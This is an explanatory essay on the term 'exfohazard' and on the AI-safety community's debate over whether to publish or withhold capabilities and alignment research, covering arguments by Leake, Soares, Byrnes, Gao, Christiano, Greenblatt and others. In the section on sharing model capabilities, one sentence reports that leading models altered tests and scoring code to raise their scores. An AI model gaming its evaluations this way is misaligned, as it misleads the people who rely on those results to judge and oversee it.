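# Exfohazards: information that is safe within a group but harmful if it spreads

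## What the word means and where it came from

An exfohazard is true information that does not harm the person who knows it but harms everyone if many people learn it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the word in July 2022 on the online forum LessWrong. His example was a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of common household materials. An ordinary person would lose nothing by learning the method and might profit by using or selling it, but society as a whole would prefer that nobody knew it.

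The main example today is a capabilities insight in AI, which is an idea that would help someone build a more capable system, such as a change to the training procedure that gets the same performance from half the computing power. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems more capable, whatever their goals, for example by making them better at writing software or cheaper to train. Alignment research is work on making them pursue the goals their makers intend. Anyone who fears that very powerful systems will arrive before people know how to align them has a reason to keep capabilities insights quiet. Alignment researchers run into these insights too, because someone studying how a system learns may notice how to make it learn faster.

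### Bostrom's broader term

"Exfohazard" is a play on "infohazard", which is short for "information hazard". In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that may hurt someone or help someone to do harm. The definition excludes harm from false information. The paper catalogues these hazards and does not try to weigh the harms of knowledge against its benefits.

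Bostrom's "Information Hazards" first sorts hazards by how the information travels. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard needs no specifics. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer requires, and sometimes a demonstration that something can work is enough. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public, because pointing to the most potent ones saves an adversary a long search. Bostrom adds three subtler modes: imitation, what a message reveals about its sender, and the effect of vivid presentation. An insight about AI capabilities could do harm in any of the first three ways. Someone might publish a full training recipe, mention that a certain approach works, or remark on which old paper deserves a second look.

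A second classification, by effect, includes cases that have little to do with bombs. A competitiveness hazard arises when someone loses a job to a rival who knew more. An embarrassment hazard involves facts that would shame someone. A spoiler hazard threatens fun that depends on suspense. Bostrom's example is his father, who would avoid the news all day so he could watch a soccer match in the evening, only for Bostrom's grandfather to hint at the score. Even a tip to the police about a wanted man's whereabouts is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. The definition therefore counts harm to anyone, even when the information does more good than harm overall, as it may when the better-informed applicant gets the job and only the rival loses out.

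In February 2020, Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, published an explainer noting that some people used "information hazard" only for information that hurts the person who learns it. The group treated this as a misuse because the concept is most important for large technological dangers, and it suggested "knowledge hazard" or "direct information hazard" for the narrower meaning.

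### The split of July 2022

In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, posted on 15 July 2022, Yudkowsky proposed the reverse, keeping "infohazard" for the narrower and stranger case in which people would themselves say "Don't tell me that". His standard example is a book spoiler. Forum users who hide a novel's ending behind a spoiler tag do it to protect the reader and gain nothing from the secrecy themselves. Knowledge of the household bomb, by contrast, helps the average person who hears it but damages society when many people have it. Yudkowsky thought that "infohazard" had picked up "strange and mystical connotations" from the narrow use, and he did not want them attached to a much more mundane kind of danger.

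Readers of an earlier, longer Facebook version of the post had suggested "malinfo" and "sociohazard" as names for this kind of information, and Yudkowsky leaned towards "sociohazard". Then a LessWrong user called shminux joked that it was not an in-fohazard but an out-fo hazard. Yudkowsky added a note to the post saying he liked "outfohazard" even better, and later a second note saying that his mind kept changing the word to "exfohazard", so that was presumably what it should be.

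The distinction comes down to two questions. Would the hearer want to know it? And is the group worse off if many people do?

| Information | Would the hearer want to know? | Is the group worse off if many know? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending of a novel | No, if still reading it | Only through each reader's own loss | Infohazard in the narrow sense |
| The smallpox genome | Indifferent, or curious | Yes | Exfohazard |
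| Someone's embarrassing secret | Often yes | Usually not; one person is | Plain secret |
| An AI training trick | Yes, it may be worth money | Disputed | Exfohazard, if fears about AI are sound |

Bostrom's definition can cover all four rows. Yudkowsky's own, more realistic example is the smallpox genome. He would rather nobody could find it, though he did not expect reading it to damage his mind. One commenter's reaction shows roughly how an exfohazard looks to the hearer. The commenter admitted to saving what might be the sequence in a text file, unable to resist once it turned out to be available.

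The first question is easy to settle by describing the information in general terms and asking the hearer. The second requires a forecast. Hardly anyone disputes the forecast for smallpox, but the forecast for the training trick depends on how dangerous more capable AI would be and how soon somebody else would have found the same trick. People who agree on every definition can still disagree about both.

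The table includes the embarrassing secret because Yudkowsky had insisted on that category seven months earlier. He was replying to an essay by Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded. He wrote that English already has a word, "secret", for cases where B's knowledge helps B and hurts A. He argued that a technical term should be kept for the rarer cases in which a true fact harms the person who knows it, or harms a group when all its members know it. His example of the group case was a spell for making antimatter, which leaves all wizards worse off if all of them can cast it. He called this a "group infohazard", which is the same idea as an exfohazard.

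### Objections to a new word

Many replies to the 2022 post accepted the distinction but objected to the vocabulary. One commenter argued that Bostrom's paper had already fixed the meaning of "infohazard" and that redefining it would only confuse people. Another answered that anyone who appeals to Bostrom's definition has to accept all of it, including cases such as rival job applicants, and that hardly anyone who says "infohazard" about smallpox intends to do so. The first commenter partly conceded the point but was content with the broad word because listeners can tell from context which kind of danger the speaker means.

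A second proposal kept the split but swapped the labels. The argument was that collectively dangerous information is more important and comes up more often, so it should keep "infohazard", and information that harms its knower should become "cognitohazard". The blogger eukaryote had suggested this in February 2020, borrowing the word from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror-fiction site. The main objection was that many readers first meet "infohazard" in fiction, where it means knowledge that hurts the knower. One of those readers thought it would be easier to get scholars to change their terms than to get novelists to change theirs. Others felt that "cognitohazard" suits things that scramble a person's thinking and is an odd name for a spoiler.

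Some people also defended plain English. They argued that "harmful info" has as many syllables as "infohazard" and needs no explanation, and that a speaker can always say it would be bad for the community if something spread. Others replied that more precise terms help people think about finer distinctions, as long as the speaker can explain on request, without jargon, who would be hurt and how. Being able to explain this matters more than the choice of word, and the most serious complaint about the vocabulary is that speakers can use it to avoid giving the explanation.

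### Self-interest and the language of hazard

Taylor's essay *Infohazard is a predominantly conflict theoretic concept* (2021) predates the word "exfohazard" but contains most of the arguments against it. She argues that when people call information hazardous, there is usually a conflict of interests, and often one that somebody is hiding.

She begins with a standard result in decision theory that an ideally rational agent, deciding alone, can never expect to do worse by learning a fact. Suppose the world is in some state w, the agent picks an action a, and the outcome is worth u(w, a). Without the fact, the agent must choose one action for all the states it thinks possible, so it takes the one with the highest average value. With the fact, it can choose the best action for each thing it might learn. This cannot lower the average, because the agent can still pick the same action every time.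 A true fact can mislead the agent in a particular case, but the agent cannot expect this in advance. For example, suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 6 in any weather, and going without is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, with rain and dry equally likely. An agent with no forecast takes the umbrella and gets 6. An agent with a perfect forecast gets 10 on dry days and 6 on wet ones, an average of 8.

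If people were like this, nothing would be an infohazard in Yudkowsky's narrow sense. They aren't, and Taylor accepts that real infohazards exist. Still, given this result, anyone who withholds a fact from others for their own good needs to justify doing so.

The theorem doesn't cover exfohazards, because their harm comes from what other people do with the knowledge. Taylor therefore also looked for groups whose members all want the same thing and yet do worse by knowing more. The best example she could find was a pair of friends who must meet at a coffee shop without being able to talk beforehand. If they know of one shop, they meet there. If a billboard tells both of them about a second, they may end up in different places. The example works only when the two shops are about equally good. If the new one is clearly better, both friends go there, and if it is clearly worse, both ignore it.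 Harmful truths are rare among people who share goals and much easier to find among people whose goals differ. For example, a player of the strategy game StarCraft who tells the opponent which units are coming will probably lose.

Taylor then classified 33 types of hazard from Bostrom's paper and found that 12 were plainly adversarial, 5 included adversarial situations, 2 were ambiguously adversarial, and 2 more involved people whose interests diverged. The remaining 12 mostly depended on people falling short of ideal rationality. She gave the tally limited weight because Bostrom's examples might be a biased sample. The tally also omits the last entry in Bostrom's table, "development hazard", which concerns the dangers of progress itself and is arguably the closest to an AI capabilities insight.

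Taylor's social argument is harder to dismiss. She observes that cult leaders commonly tell followers they are not yet ready for certain knowledge. The followers cannot check this because the leaders withhold the evidence they would need. The leaders themselves chose to learn it and seldom regret doing so. Taylor saw a similar pattern in serious uses of "infohazard", where the prospect of a world-ending disaster ends up "justifying centralization of information in a small inner ring". She advises people to work out who loses by the concealment and, as in poker, to suspect that they are the loser if they cannot identify one.

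The commenter localdeity applied this argument to the 2022 post, saying that ordinary listeners take Bostrom's term to mean "information we should all want suppressed", while its technical definition also covers "information I want suppressed". Speakers can exploit that gap with a well-known trick, making a bold claim, retreating to a modest one when challenged, and returning to the bold one once the challenger leaves. Localdeity imagined a church official who calls it an infohazard for the congregation to learn that a priest molested children twenty years ago. The official lets people conclude that the congregation is too fragile for the truth but, if challenged, claims to have meant only that the news would be distressing. Localdeity suggested treating the word as an admission of self-interest unless the speaker gives reasons. Localdeity was also uneasy that anyone wanted a short word for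 this, since languages tend to give their shortest words to the things people talk about most.

Other commenters took the suspicion too far. One compared the usage to plutocrats who keep the public poor and call money a "finance-hazard", and would distrust anyone who calls something hazardous without wanting protection from it. Another argued that people who sincerely believe in exfohazards should avoid learning them. But an exfohazard is by definition harmless to the person who knows it, so a virologist can consistently want to read the smallpox genome and keep it from the public. A liar could behave the same way, so a listener can learn very little about a speaker's sincerity from the speaker's own behaviour.

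Yudkowsky's narrower words remove some of the ambiguity. A person who says "exfohazard" has claimed that the group would suffer, and cannot later say they meant only that the news would hurt them personally. Yet one participant in the exchange with localdeity pointed out that people with something to hide will switch to whichever word currently sounds best, and "exfohazard" sounds very public-spirited. The claim is also hard to test, because the listener cannot examine the information without receiving it. But a speaker can usually say who might misuse the information, roughly how, and who goes without if it stays private. Refusing to say even that much is a fair reason for doubt.

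### How far the word caught on

The word has seen modest use. As of August 2026, three titles listed under LessWrong's *Information Hazards* tag contain "exfohazard" or a form of it, from December 2022, December 2023 and February 2025. Six titles that appeared after Yudkowsky's post contain "infohazard" instead, including the internal policy that the AI company Conjecture published two weeks after his post. The newest entry under the tag dates from November 2025. The tag's description gives Bostrom's definition and a copy of his table. It does not contain "exfohazard", although an editor revised it in February 2024.

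Two people later reviewed Yudkowsky's post for the forum. One had first seen the word only a couple of weeks earlier and saw no need for it, since people in biodefence already use "infohazard" in Bostrom's sense, but acknowledged that usage in AI might be different. The other uses "exfohazard" a lot and had little to add.

*Can knowledge hurt you?*, an explanatory video released by the YouTube channel Rational Animations in February 2025, equates exfohazards with what the researcher Anders Sandberg had called "external information hazards" in a 2020 lecture: information that would let someone cause harm, through malice or incompetence. The script, by Liu and Writer, gives as examples any knowledge that would make it easier to build a rogue AI and a simpler method of making fentanyl, which somebody published anonymously online in the 1990s and illegal laboratories adopted. But Liu and Writer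 also include corporate trade secrets, which fail Yudkowsky's second question because the owner loses when a competitor learns one, while the public may well gain. This popular usage has begun to extend the word to the ordinary secrets that Yudkowsky wanted to keep separate.

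## The case for keeping AI ideas private

Tamsin Leake, a co-founder of Orthogonal, a group working on the theory of goal-directed agents, has made the broadest case for keeping AI ideas private. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, posted on LessWrong on 2 May 2024, Leake argued that basically any idea about AI is a potential exfohazard and belongs in private conversation between trusted alignment researchers.

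The argument starts from Leake's claim that building a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at every kind of thinking, is much harder if it must have the right goals than if any goals will do. Far more people work on the easier task, with far more money and equipment. Very little research helps only the harder task, because a few changes turn a design for an aligned AI into a design for an unaligned one. A method for seeing what a model is doing, or for making it more helpful, is useful to everyone who builds models. Most of the people who could use it are trying to build superintelligence, and few of them are trying to align it.

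Leake also argues that if people who care about alignment tend to reason better, they need other people's ideas less, so publishing helps them less than it helps people who don't care about alignment. This step is weaker than the rest of the argument, which doesn't depend on it. Even if the premise is true, better reasoners may also get more out of a new result. One commenter pointed out that alignment researchers have few benchmarks to check their ideas against, so they may need outside criticism more than capabilities researchers do.

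Leake's test for a piece of work is whether it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. Somebody has to learn how to align a superintelligence before anybody builds one, so a paper that brings alignment one month closer and superintelligence two months closer makes things worse. Some work passes the test, and in the comments Leake approved of research on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it those goals, and of decision theory, though even some of that could backfire. Leake also explained there that the post was meant to make people weigh the decision to publish, which is a milder request than the one in its title.

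One critic found it strange to treat helpful AI as a danger, since the original fear was that nobody could make AI helpful at all. Leake seemed to object only to helping the wrong people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, granted that the critic had good points but replied that an AI can be helpful in the short run without being aligned in any deeper sense. Many developers want to build very powerful systems without making them safe, and a tool that helps developers build whatever they want will help them do that too. Habryka added that a company can earn billions from a more capable system while everyone else bears the risk of catastrophe, so research that makes AI more profitable attracts investors who don't account for the danger. This is a better argument than Leake's claim about who reasons well, because it doesn't assume that anyone is stupid or wicked. But it only applies if the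 research noticeably affects what companies can build, and Leo Gao and others replied that such ideas are rare.

### Why lost time may cost more than lost work

A researcher might accept all this and still publish because the work advances alignment twice as much as it advances capabilities. Nate Soares of MIRI answers this argument with a toy example in which aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as generally capable as people, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of that work, 900 person-years divide into five-year pieces that can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four 25-year pieces. These can also be done in parallel, but adding people cannot shorten any of them, so the whole project takes at least 25 years.

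Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work, of which 900 can be done in parallel, and the rest will take 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. But if someone publishes work that completes all 900 parallel person-years and brings AGI two years closer, alignment fails with nine-tenths of the work done, because the rest still takes 25 years and only 24 are left.

Soares chose 26 years so that losing two would make the project fail. In this model, losing two years would do no harm if AGI were 40 years away, and the project would fail regardless if it were 20 years away. Nobody knows the date, so anyone who gives up two years accepts some chance of causing the failure. The more important assumption is that some of the work has to be done in sequence. Soares thinks theoretical work is the clearest case, because a field may need to build on slightly wrong concepts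 for a generation before younger researchers find better ones. Observing how existing models behave is much easier to divide among a large team.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, gives more reasons in *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023). Most things do not happen ten times faster with ten times as many people. It takes years to persuade a field of a counterintuitive idea, or to build and debug complicated tools. A safety team that starts when AGI is nearly finished may discover too late to start again that the whole approach is wrong.

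The example would be much weaker if AI systems could do the theoretical work themselves and complete decades of thinking in months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) considers this possibility and advises against relying on it. Early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones might be unsafe to build before somebody has solved it. That is a good reason for caution, but the example depends on how long the serial work would take, which is still unknown.

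### Leake's answers to objections

Many researchers defend a post by saying that its contents are already public. Leake replies that "already out there" is a matter of degree, and that if a ship has 85% sailed, nobody should help it to 87%. This answer mostly holds, because drawing attention to an idea can do harm even when the idea is public, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. For the same reason, Leake thinks that labelling an idea as frightening doesn't make it safe to post. The amount of harm depends on whose attention the post draws. Large AI companies would learn little from a forum post about a technique they all already use.

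Another defence of sharing an idea is that it is too small to matter. Leake answers that the direction of the effect is what counts, and that the world's chances depend on many small effects. This is right when the direction is known, since a small harm with no offsetting benefit is still a harm. But people disagree about the direction for most alignment work, and silence has drawbacks too, such as losing the readers who would have caught a mistake. A usable rule also has to allow some capabilities progress because, as one commenter objected, somebody who tolerates none can never discuss AI in a group.

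Leake's answer to the last objection, that alignment will never be solved if nobody publishes, is her weakest. She says, correctly, that solving it in private would be harder but not impossible, and that a bad situation doesn't show that the alternative is better. But her argument depends on whether alignment or superintelligence comes first, and she estimates only how publishing affects one of those dates. If silence delays alignment by five years and superintelligence by one, it fails her own test. She also admitted that no infrastructure existed for sharing research privately and suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime. Researchers would then have to do the slow serial thinking, where delays matter most, without colleagues.

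### Waiting for somebody else to publish

Byrnes has a narrower argument that avoids some of these problems. He describes alignment researchers asking him how he expects AGI to work and assuring him that the answer would help them do good safety research. He declines to answer because, he says, his opinions are either wrong or likely to speed up AGI. He explains his reasoning in an exchange under the same post. Suppose he knows some fact X, which is essential for building AGI and would also lead a colleague to a useful alignment idea, Y. Somebody will publish X sooner or later, and the colleague can work on Y then. If a company discovers X and keeps it secret, its own safety team can work on Y, and the company can go more slowly because its competitors don't have X.

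Suppose that publishing X now, instead of waiting for somebody else to find it, brings both X and AGI forward by three years. People have the same amount of time between X and AGI to work on Y either way, but they have three years less for alignment work that doesn't need X. Waiting is therefore better, as long as there is enough of that other work to do. Byrnes thinks there is plenty, and cites a list of 200 interpretability projects among his examples, although Leake would rather nobody published the results of such projects.

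The conclusion changes if something other than X, such as a shortage of chips, determines when AGI arrives. In that case, publishing X early gives people more time to work on Y without making AGI arrive sooner. The argument is therefore strongest for an insight whose absence is delaying AGI, and much weaker for ordinary papers.

Byrnes decides case by case whether to publish an idea. In October 2023, a LessWrong user called 307th complained in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* that fear of speeding up AI was paralysing the alignment community. Byrnes replied in the comments that not publishing is "a clear win" for ideas like X, but that he does publish when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. He finds these decisions stressful and expects never to know whether he chose correctly.

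### Closing some interpretability research

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, is a hard case because many people regard it as safety work. Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supported the field but advised its researchers to keep their work private once it gave them an understanding that could significantly advance capabilities. He would have liked a network of people across organisations who shared freely with each other and promised not to use what they learned to make AI more capable.

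Soares's advice is more limited than Leake's. He thought it much more important to keep research aimed directly at capabilities private. He also guessed that interpretability was not yet close to dangerous insights, and that making it private early would slow a field that needed to grow. But he expected that if researchers ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, they would first find serious capabilities improvements. It is hard to know when the field has reached that point, and Soares left the judgement to the researchers, who have a career incentive to publish.

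The best reply in the comments is that interpretability produces tools as well as insights, and that tools improve through use. Cars improved through thousands of small changes, as did the open-source software that people use to train models. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone who trains a model could easily look inside it. Secrecy does far more harm when progress comes from thousands of users reporting faults than when a field is waiting for one great discovery.

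### Keeping quiet about the danger itself

Thane Ruthenis applied the idea of an exfohazard to warnings about AI in *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* (2022). Ruthenis supposes that researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment and can give a superintelligence any goal. Whoever controls it can then permanently impose their values on the future. Ruthenis thinks that most governments and most of the public would choose badly, and that the result could be "hyperexistential", meaning worse than extinction. Describing a paradise to a machine takes about as much precision as describing a hell, so a method that works for one will also work for the other.

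On this view, the dangerous knowledge is an understanding detailed enough to make a powerful person ask whose values the AI will serve, and whether it could serve their own. Ruthenis would still tell politicians that more capable AI is dangerous, without fully explaining why, and would try to persuade the heads of AI companies. Ruthenis thought the final choice should go to a small group of thoughtful altruists, "probably sampled from this community", but disliked how this sounded and compared the feeling to being a film villain. The proposed group also closely resembles the inner ring that Jessica Taylor had warned about a year earlier.

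The main reply accepted much of the logic but rejected the plan. The commenter argued that governments and armies employ clever people and will notice what AI can do long before anyone finishes building AGI. If they are going to take over the leading projects anyway, the commenter said, it is better that they have already thought about alignment. Ruthenis answered that they might not have time if progress were fast enough. Another commenter asked who wants such a terrible future, since most people wish humanity well in the abstract, and Ruthenis pointed to fanatics and xenophobes. The first reply is stronger because, even if Ruthenis is right about human nature, keeping a secret from governments is only useful if they would not otherwise find it out.

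### From a norm to a law

Leake's request can only restrain people who already agree with her, so anyone else can still publish the same idea. A law would bind everyone, and MIRI has proposed one. MIRI's strategy is the opposite of Ruthenis's because it depends on world leaders understanding the danger well enough to act.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published by MIRI in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs and restricts some AI research. The restrictions cover training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to build, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. An international body would classify restricted research as "controlled", which governments must monitor,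 or "banned", which they must prevent. Member states could not share banned research in any way, including by teaching or publishing it.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it here because limits on hardware would soon have little effect if everyone could read about better methods. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. The treaty would require monitoring for any group of more than 16 high-end chips, but at that rate a single chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. A December 2025 analysis from MIRI suggests that the fall might be sixtyfold a year for capabilities that some model has already reached, which would shorten the period to about eight months.

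The closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. Whether this is compatible with free speech remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The treaty would also have each country set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, which is roughly what Leake found missing. Researchers who broke the rules would face penalties.

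Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how countries might reach one in stages, beginning with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for things like attacks on critical infrastructure. Enforcement is another problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready to use. The number of people to watch may be manageable, since Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects but are less sure the agencies would notice a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers. They suggest that countries could start with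 the funding and publication of research, which are much easier to see than the research itself.

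## The case for publishing, and whether alignment research speeds up AI

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, answered Leake that useful capabilities ideas are much rarer than she supposes. Most machine learning papers don't advance the field, and a good idea has no effect unless someone with computing power tries it. The leading researchers hear far more suggestions than they could test, so they ignore anything without strong experimental results or the support of someone they respect. Gao thinks the valuable thing is knowing which ideas are correct, so a forum post containing an untested idea adds little to the many that AI companies already have.

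Gao sympathized with caution and did not defend alignment researchers who work directly on capabilities. But he thought following Leake's advice would substantially hurt alignment. People who are too scared to talk about capabilities can become too scared to think about them, and Gao thought it was extremely valuable to understand how the best capabilities researchers expect to reach AGI.

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher formerly at Redwood Research and the AI testing group METR, endorsed Gao's points and added that alignment work has produced very few capabilities insights, if any. Leake had given no examples. Chan acknowledged that she might be keeping them secret, but thought naming a few clear cases would be worthwhile because it would persuade enough people to publish less. She could also show them to a trusted third party. If her view was instead that important insights are so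 rare that nobody should expect to have seen one yet, Chan wanted a reason to believe it. That possibility is hard to rule out. If 300 alignment papers had yielded no major capabilities insight, the true rate could still be nearly one in a hundred, and one big enough insight could outweigh the benefits of the other 99 papers.

Chan also argued in a comment that alignment researchers need outside criticism more because they have so few benchmarks. Someone who changes a training method can check whether the model's prediction error falls, but there is no comparable measure for a theory about how an AI might deceive its makers. But Chan says that anyone who finds an easy way to train models more efficiently, and confirms it in experiments, should reconsider before publishing. He doubts that people do this by accident, because testing such a method is already capabilities research.

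Chan suspected that he and Leake disagreed most about whether existing alignment research is useful. If Chan thought the research did nothing for alignment, he would want people to stop doing it, whether or not they published it.

### Why people overrate their own secrets

Beren Millidge (2023) argues in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* that an honest researcher can easily overestimate how dangerous an idea is. Someone who considers an idea too dangerous to pursue has little reason to spend days searching the literature for it. Millidge has often been told a supposedly dangerous secret and recognised it as a method that had been public for years and had produced mixed results. Researchers rarely publish failures, so an obvious idea that seems to be missing from the literature may be one that several doctoral students tried and abandoned. Secrecy also brings prestige,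 because it suggests that a person is both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check whether that is true. Millidge compares this to a party of socialist intellectuals who all say they have billion-dollar business ideas but are too principled to use them.

Millidge would let people call an idea infohazardous only if they had strong evidence for four things:

- It advances capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
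- It works on real systems at scale.
- The field does not already know it.
- It has no implications for safety.

These conditions would prevent many false alarms, but they are too strict for a general rule. A researcher could satisfy the second only by running large capabilities experiments, which a cautious person is trying to avoid. The fourth would exclude a fact like Byrnes's X, which helps with both alignment and building AGI. Millidge says the essay is aimed at overuse, and would still keep quiet about a new technique that made training a hundred times faster.

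The essay also objects to the idea that a few geniuses will solve alignment. If only the machine learning experts of 2012 had been allowed to read about later advances, most of the people who went on to make the field's discoveries would never have entered it. When a LessWrong user linked to the essay that December, under the title *The problems with the concept of an infohazard as used by the LW community*, one commenter replied that a field may depend on a few compact ideas even if it doesn't depend on a few people. These ideas would be hard to find, but once they leaked, only "grunt work" would remain. This describes an exfohazard better than most descriptions do, and it is compatible with Millidge's claim that such ideas are rare.

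### What individual withdrawal costs

307th, whose complaint about paralysis Byrnes had answered, separates three ways of slowing AI. A government can restrict everyone, companies can agree to pause, or individuals can withdraw by refusing jobs and not publishing their research. Individual withdrawal can only delay AI, since most of the field would carry on, and 307th asks whether the delay is worth the downsides.

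One drawback of withholding alignment research is that the people building the most advanced systems never see it. Another is that researchers avoid promising subjects, because anyone who works out how to align a general intelligence will probably learn something about how to build one. 307th also expects withdrawal from AI research to weaken the case for regulation. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio's warnings about AI are influential partly because they made their names in AI research. If young researchers who share their fears never publish in the field, fewer of the next generation's eminent professors will hold those fears.

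A commenter replied that Russell and Bengio are credible because they do not work for the leading companies, and that nobody had objected to the kind of research that persuaded them. Another argued that following the cautious is the safer mistake. If they are wrong, alignment slows down but capabilities slow down even more, whereas ignoring them when they are right speeds up AI for the sake of alignment work that was not very useful. It is doubtful that capabilities would slow down more, because the people who would follow the advice are mostly alignment researchers. 307th's conclusion also depends on a belief that alignment won't be very hard, which Leake would reject.

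### Telling people what models can do

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano (2023) defends publishing information about what language models can do. He had encouraged the creation of a team, later renamed METR, that tests whether AI models could be dangerous. He wanted the team to share its tests, its results, its observations of what models do well and badly, and even small improvements in the design of AI agents where these were hard to separate from the results. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps.

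Christiano thinks that developers who underestimate their systems will take too few precautions, and that governments respond mainly to evidence of what AI can do. He guesses that better public understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent, and that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress, though he calls the second figure a wild guess. He thinks the harm is small because the people pushing AI forward already have a good sense of what their models can do, and outsiders learn the most from published tests.

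His other reason is that if few people invest in agents now, easy improvements will pile up, and companies will make them all at once when investment increases. Christiano guesses that speeding AI up by one day through better agents now slows later progress by half a day, because some of the easy improvements will already have been made. He also guesses that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, since researchers will have more realistic systems to study. On these figures, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now.

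The exchange is bad for the slow theoretical work that Nate Soares worries about, because a day of that work counts the same whenever it happens, and AGI still arrives half a day sooner. Later evidence also counts against one of Christiano's supporting claims. He thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking, which is getting a high score in ways their makers did not intend. In June 2025 METR reported that leading models were altering tests and scoring code to raise their scores. The finding weakens Christiano's argument that agents are unusually safe, but it supports his argument for publishing, since outsiders learned of the problem from test results that METR released.

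### Ten to one

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, used numbers to weigh whether to publish in a comment on Leake's post. He assumed that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and that the two groups are equally able. If every safety researcher then switched to capabilities full time, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10%. If they all stopped publishing instead, safety research might slow down by 50%.

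Suppose that AGI is 20 years away if safety researchers don't publish, and that publishing speeds up capabilities by the full 10%, as if all safety researchers had switched to capabilities work while still doing their own jobs.

| | AGI arrives in | Speed of safety research | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone publishes | 18.2 years | Normal | 18.2 years' worth |
| Nobody publishes | 20 years | Half | 10 years' worth |

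Publishing is better by a wide margin, even with an unrealistically high estimate of the harm. Not publishing would be better only if it slowed safety research by less than about 9%.

Greenblatt assumes that progress is proportional to the number of people working. A tenth more people would probably add less than a tenth more progress, which makes his case stronger. The 50% figure is a supposition, and nobody has measured how much harm silence does. He also assumes that safety researchers cannot help capabilities more by accident than they would on purpose, which is wrong if they sometimes find an idea that advances capabilities far more than their numbers would suggest.

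Soares's example challenges a further assumption, that safety work progresses in proportion to the effort spent on it. If alignment needs 25 years of serial work, which has to be done in sequence, and AGI is 26 years away, a 10% speed-up would bring AGI forward to 23.6 years and alignment would fail. The example can tolerate a speed-up of at most 4%. But alignment would also fail if working without outside criticism added more than a year to the 25. If publishing helps capabilities a fifth as much as full-time work would, the speed-up is under 2% and alignment still finishes in time. It seems less likely that a field could work in near silence for 25 years and be delayed by only one. The serial argument is therefore a good reason to withhold an exceptional insight, but not to withhold everything.

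### The dispute over RLHF

The reply to Greenblatt gave reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an example of an exceptional insight of this kind. RLHF turned language models from odd text predictors into a useful product. It was developed largely by people who wanted to align AI, and it is the most important test of whether their work speeds AI up.

The method starts with a model that can already write text. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. They adjust the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

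P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The original model is then trained to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. Without the penalty, it tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons. In 2022 OpenAI applied RLHF to its language model GPT-3, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original with 175 billion. ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, followed in November 2022.

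Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, stands by his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He does not think RLHF research is automatically good, and he wants alignment researchers to show that they are working on real alignment problems. In the comments on his post, a critic argued that ChatGPT had attracted more investment than any other AI product, and that $10 billion of investment might have resulted from it. Someone in the same discussion guessed that total AI investment for 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make the $10 billion 2% to 5% of the total. Another comment attributed the failure of earlier chatbots mainly to their much weaker underlying models.

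A different defence is that someone else would have developed RLHF. John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, so he would probably have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. This is plausible, but it reduces the credit alignment researchers deserve for RLHF as well as the blame. If the method was coming anyway, developing it early only gave them some extra years to study it.

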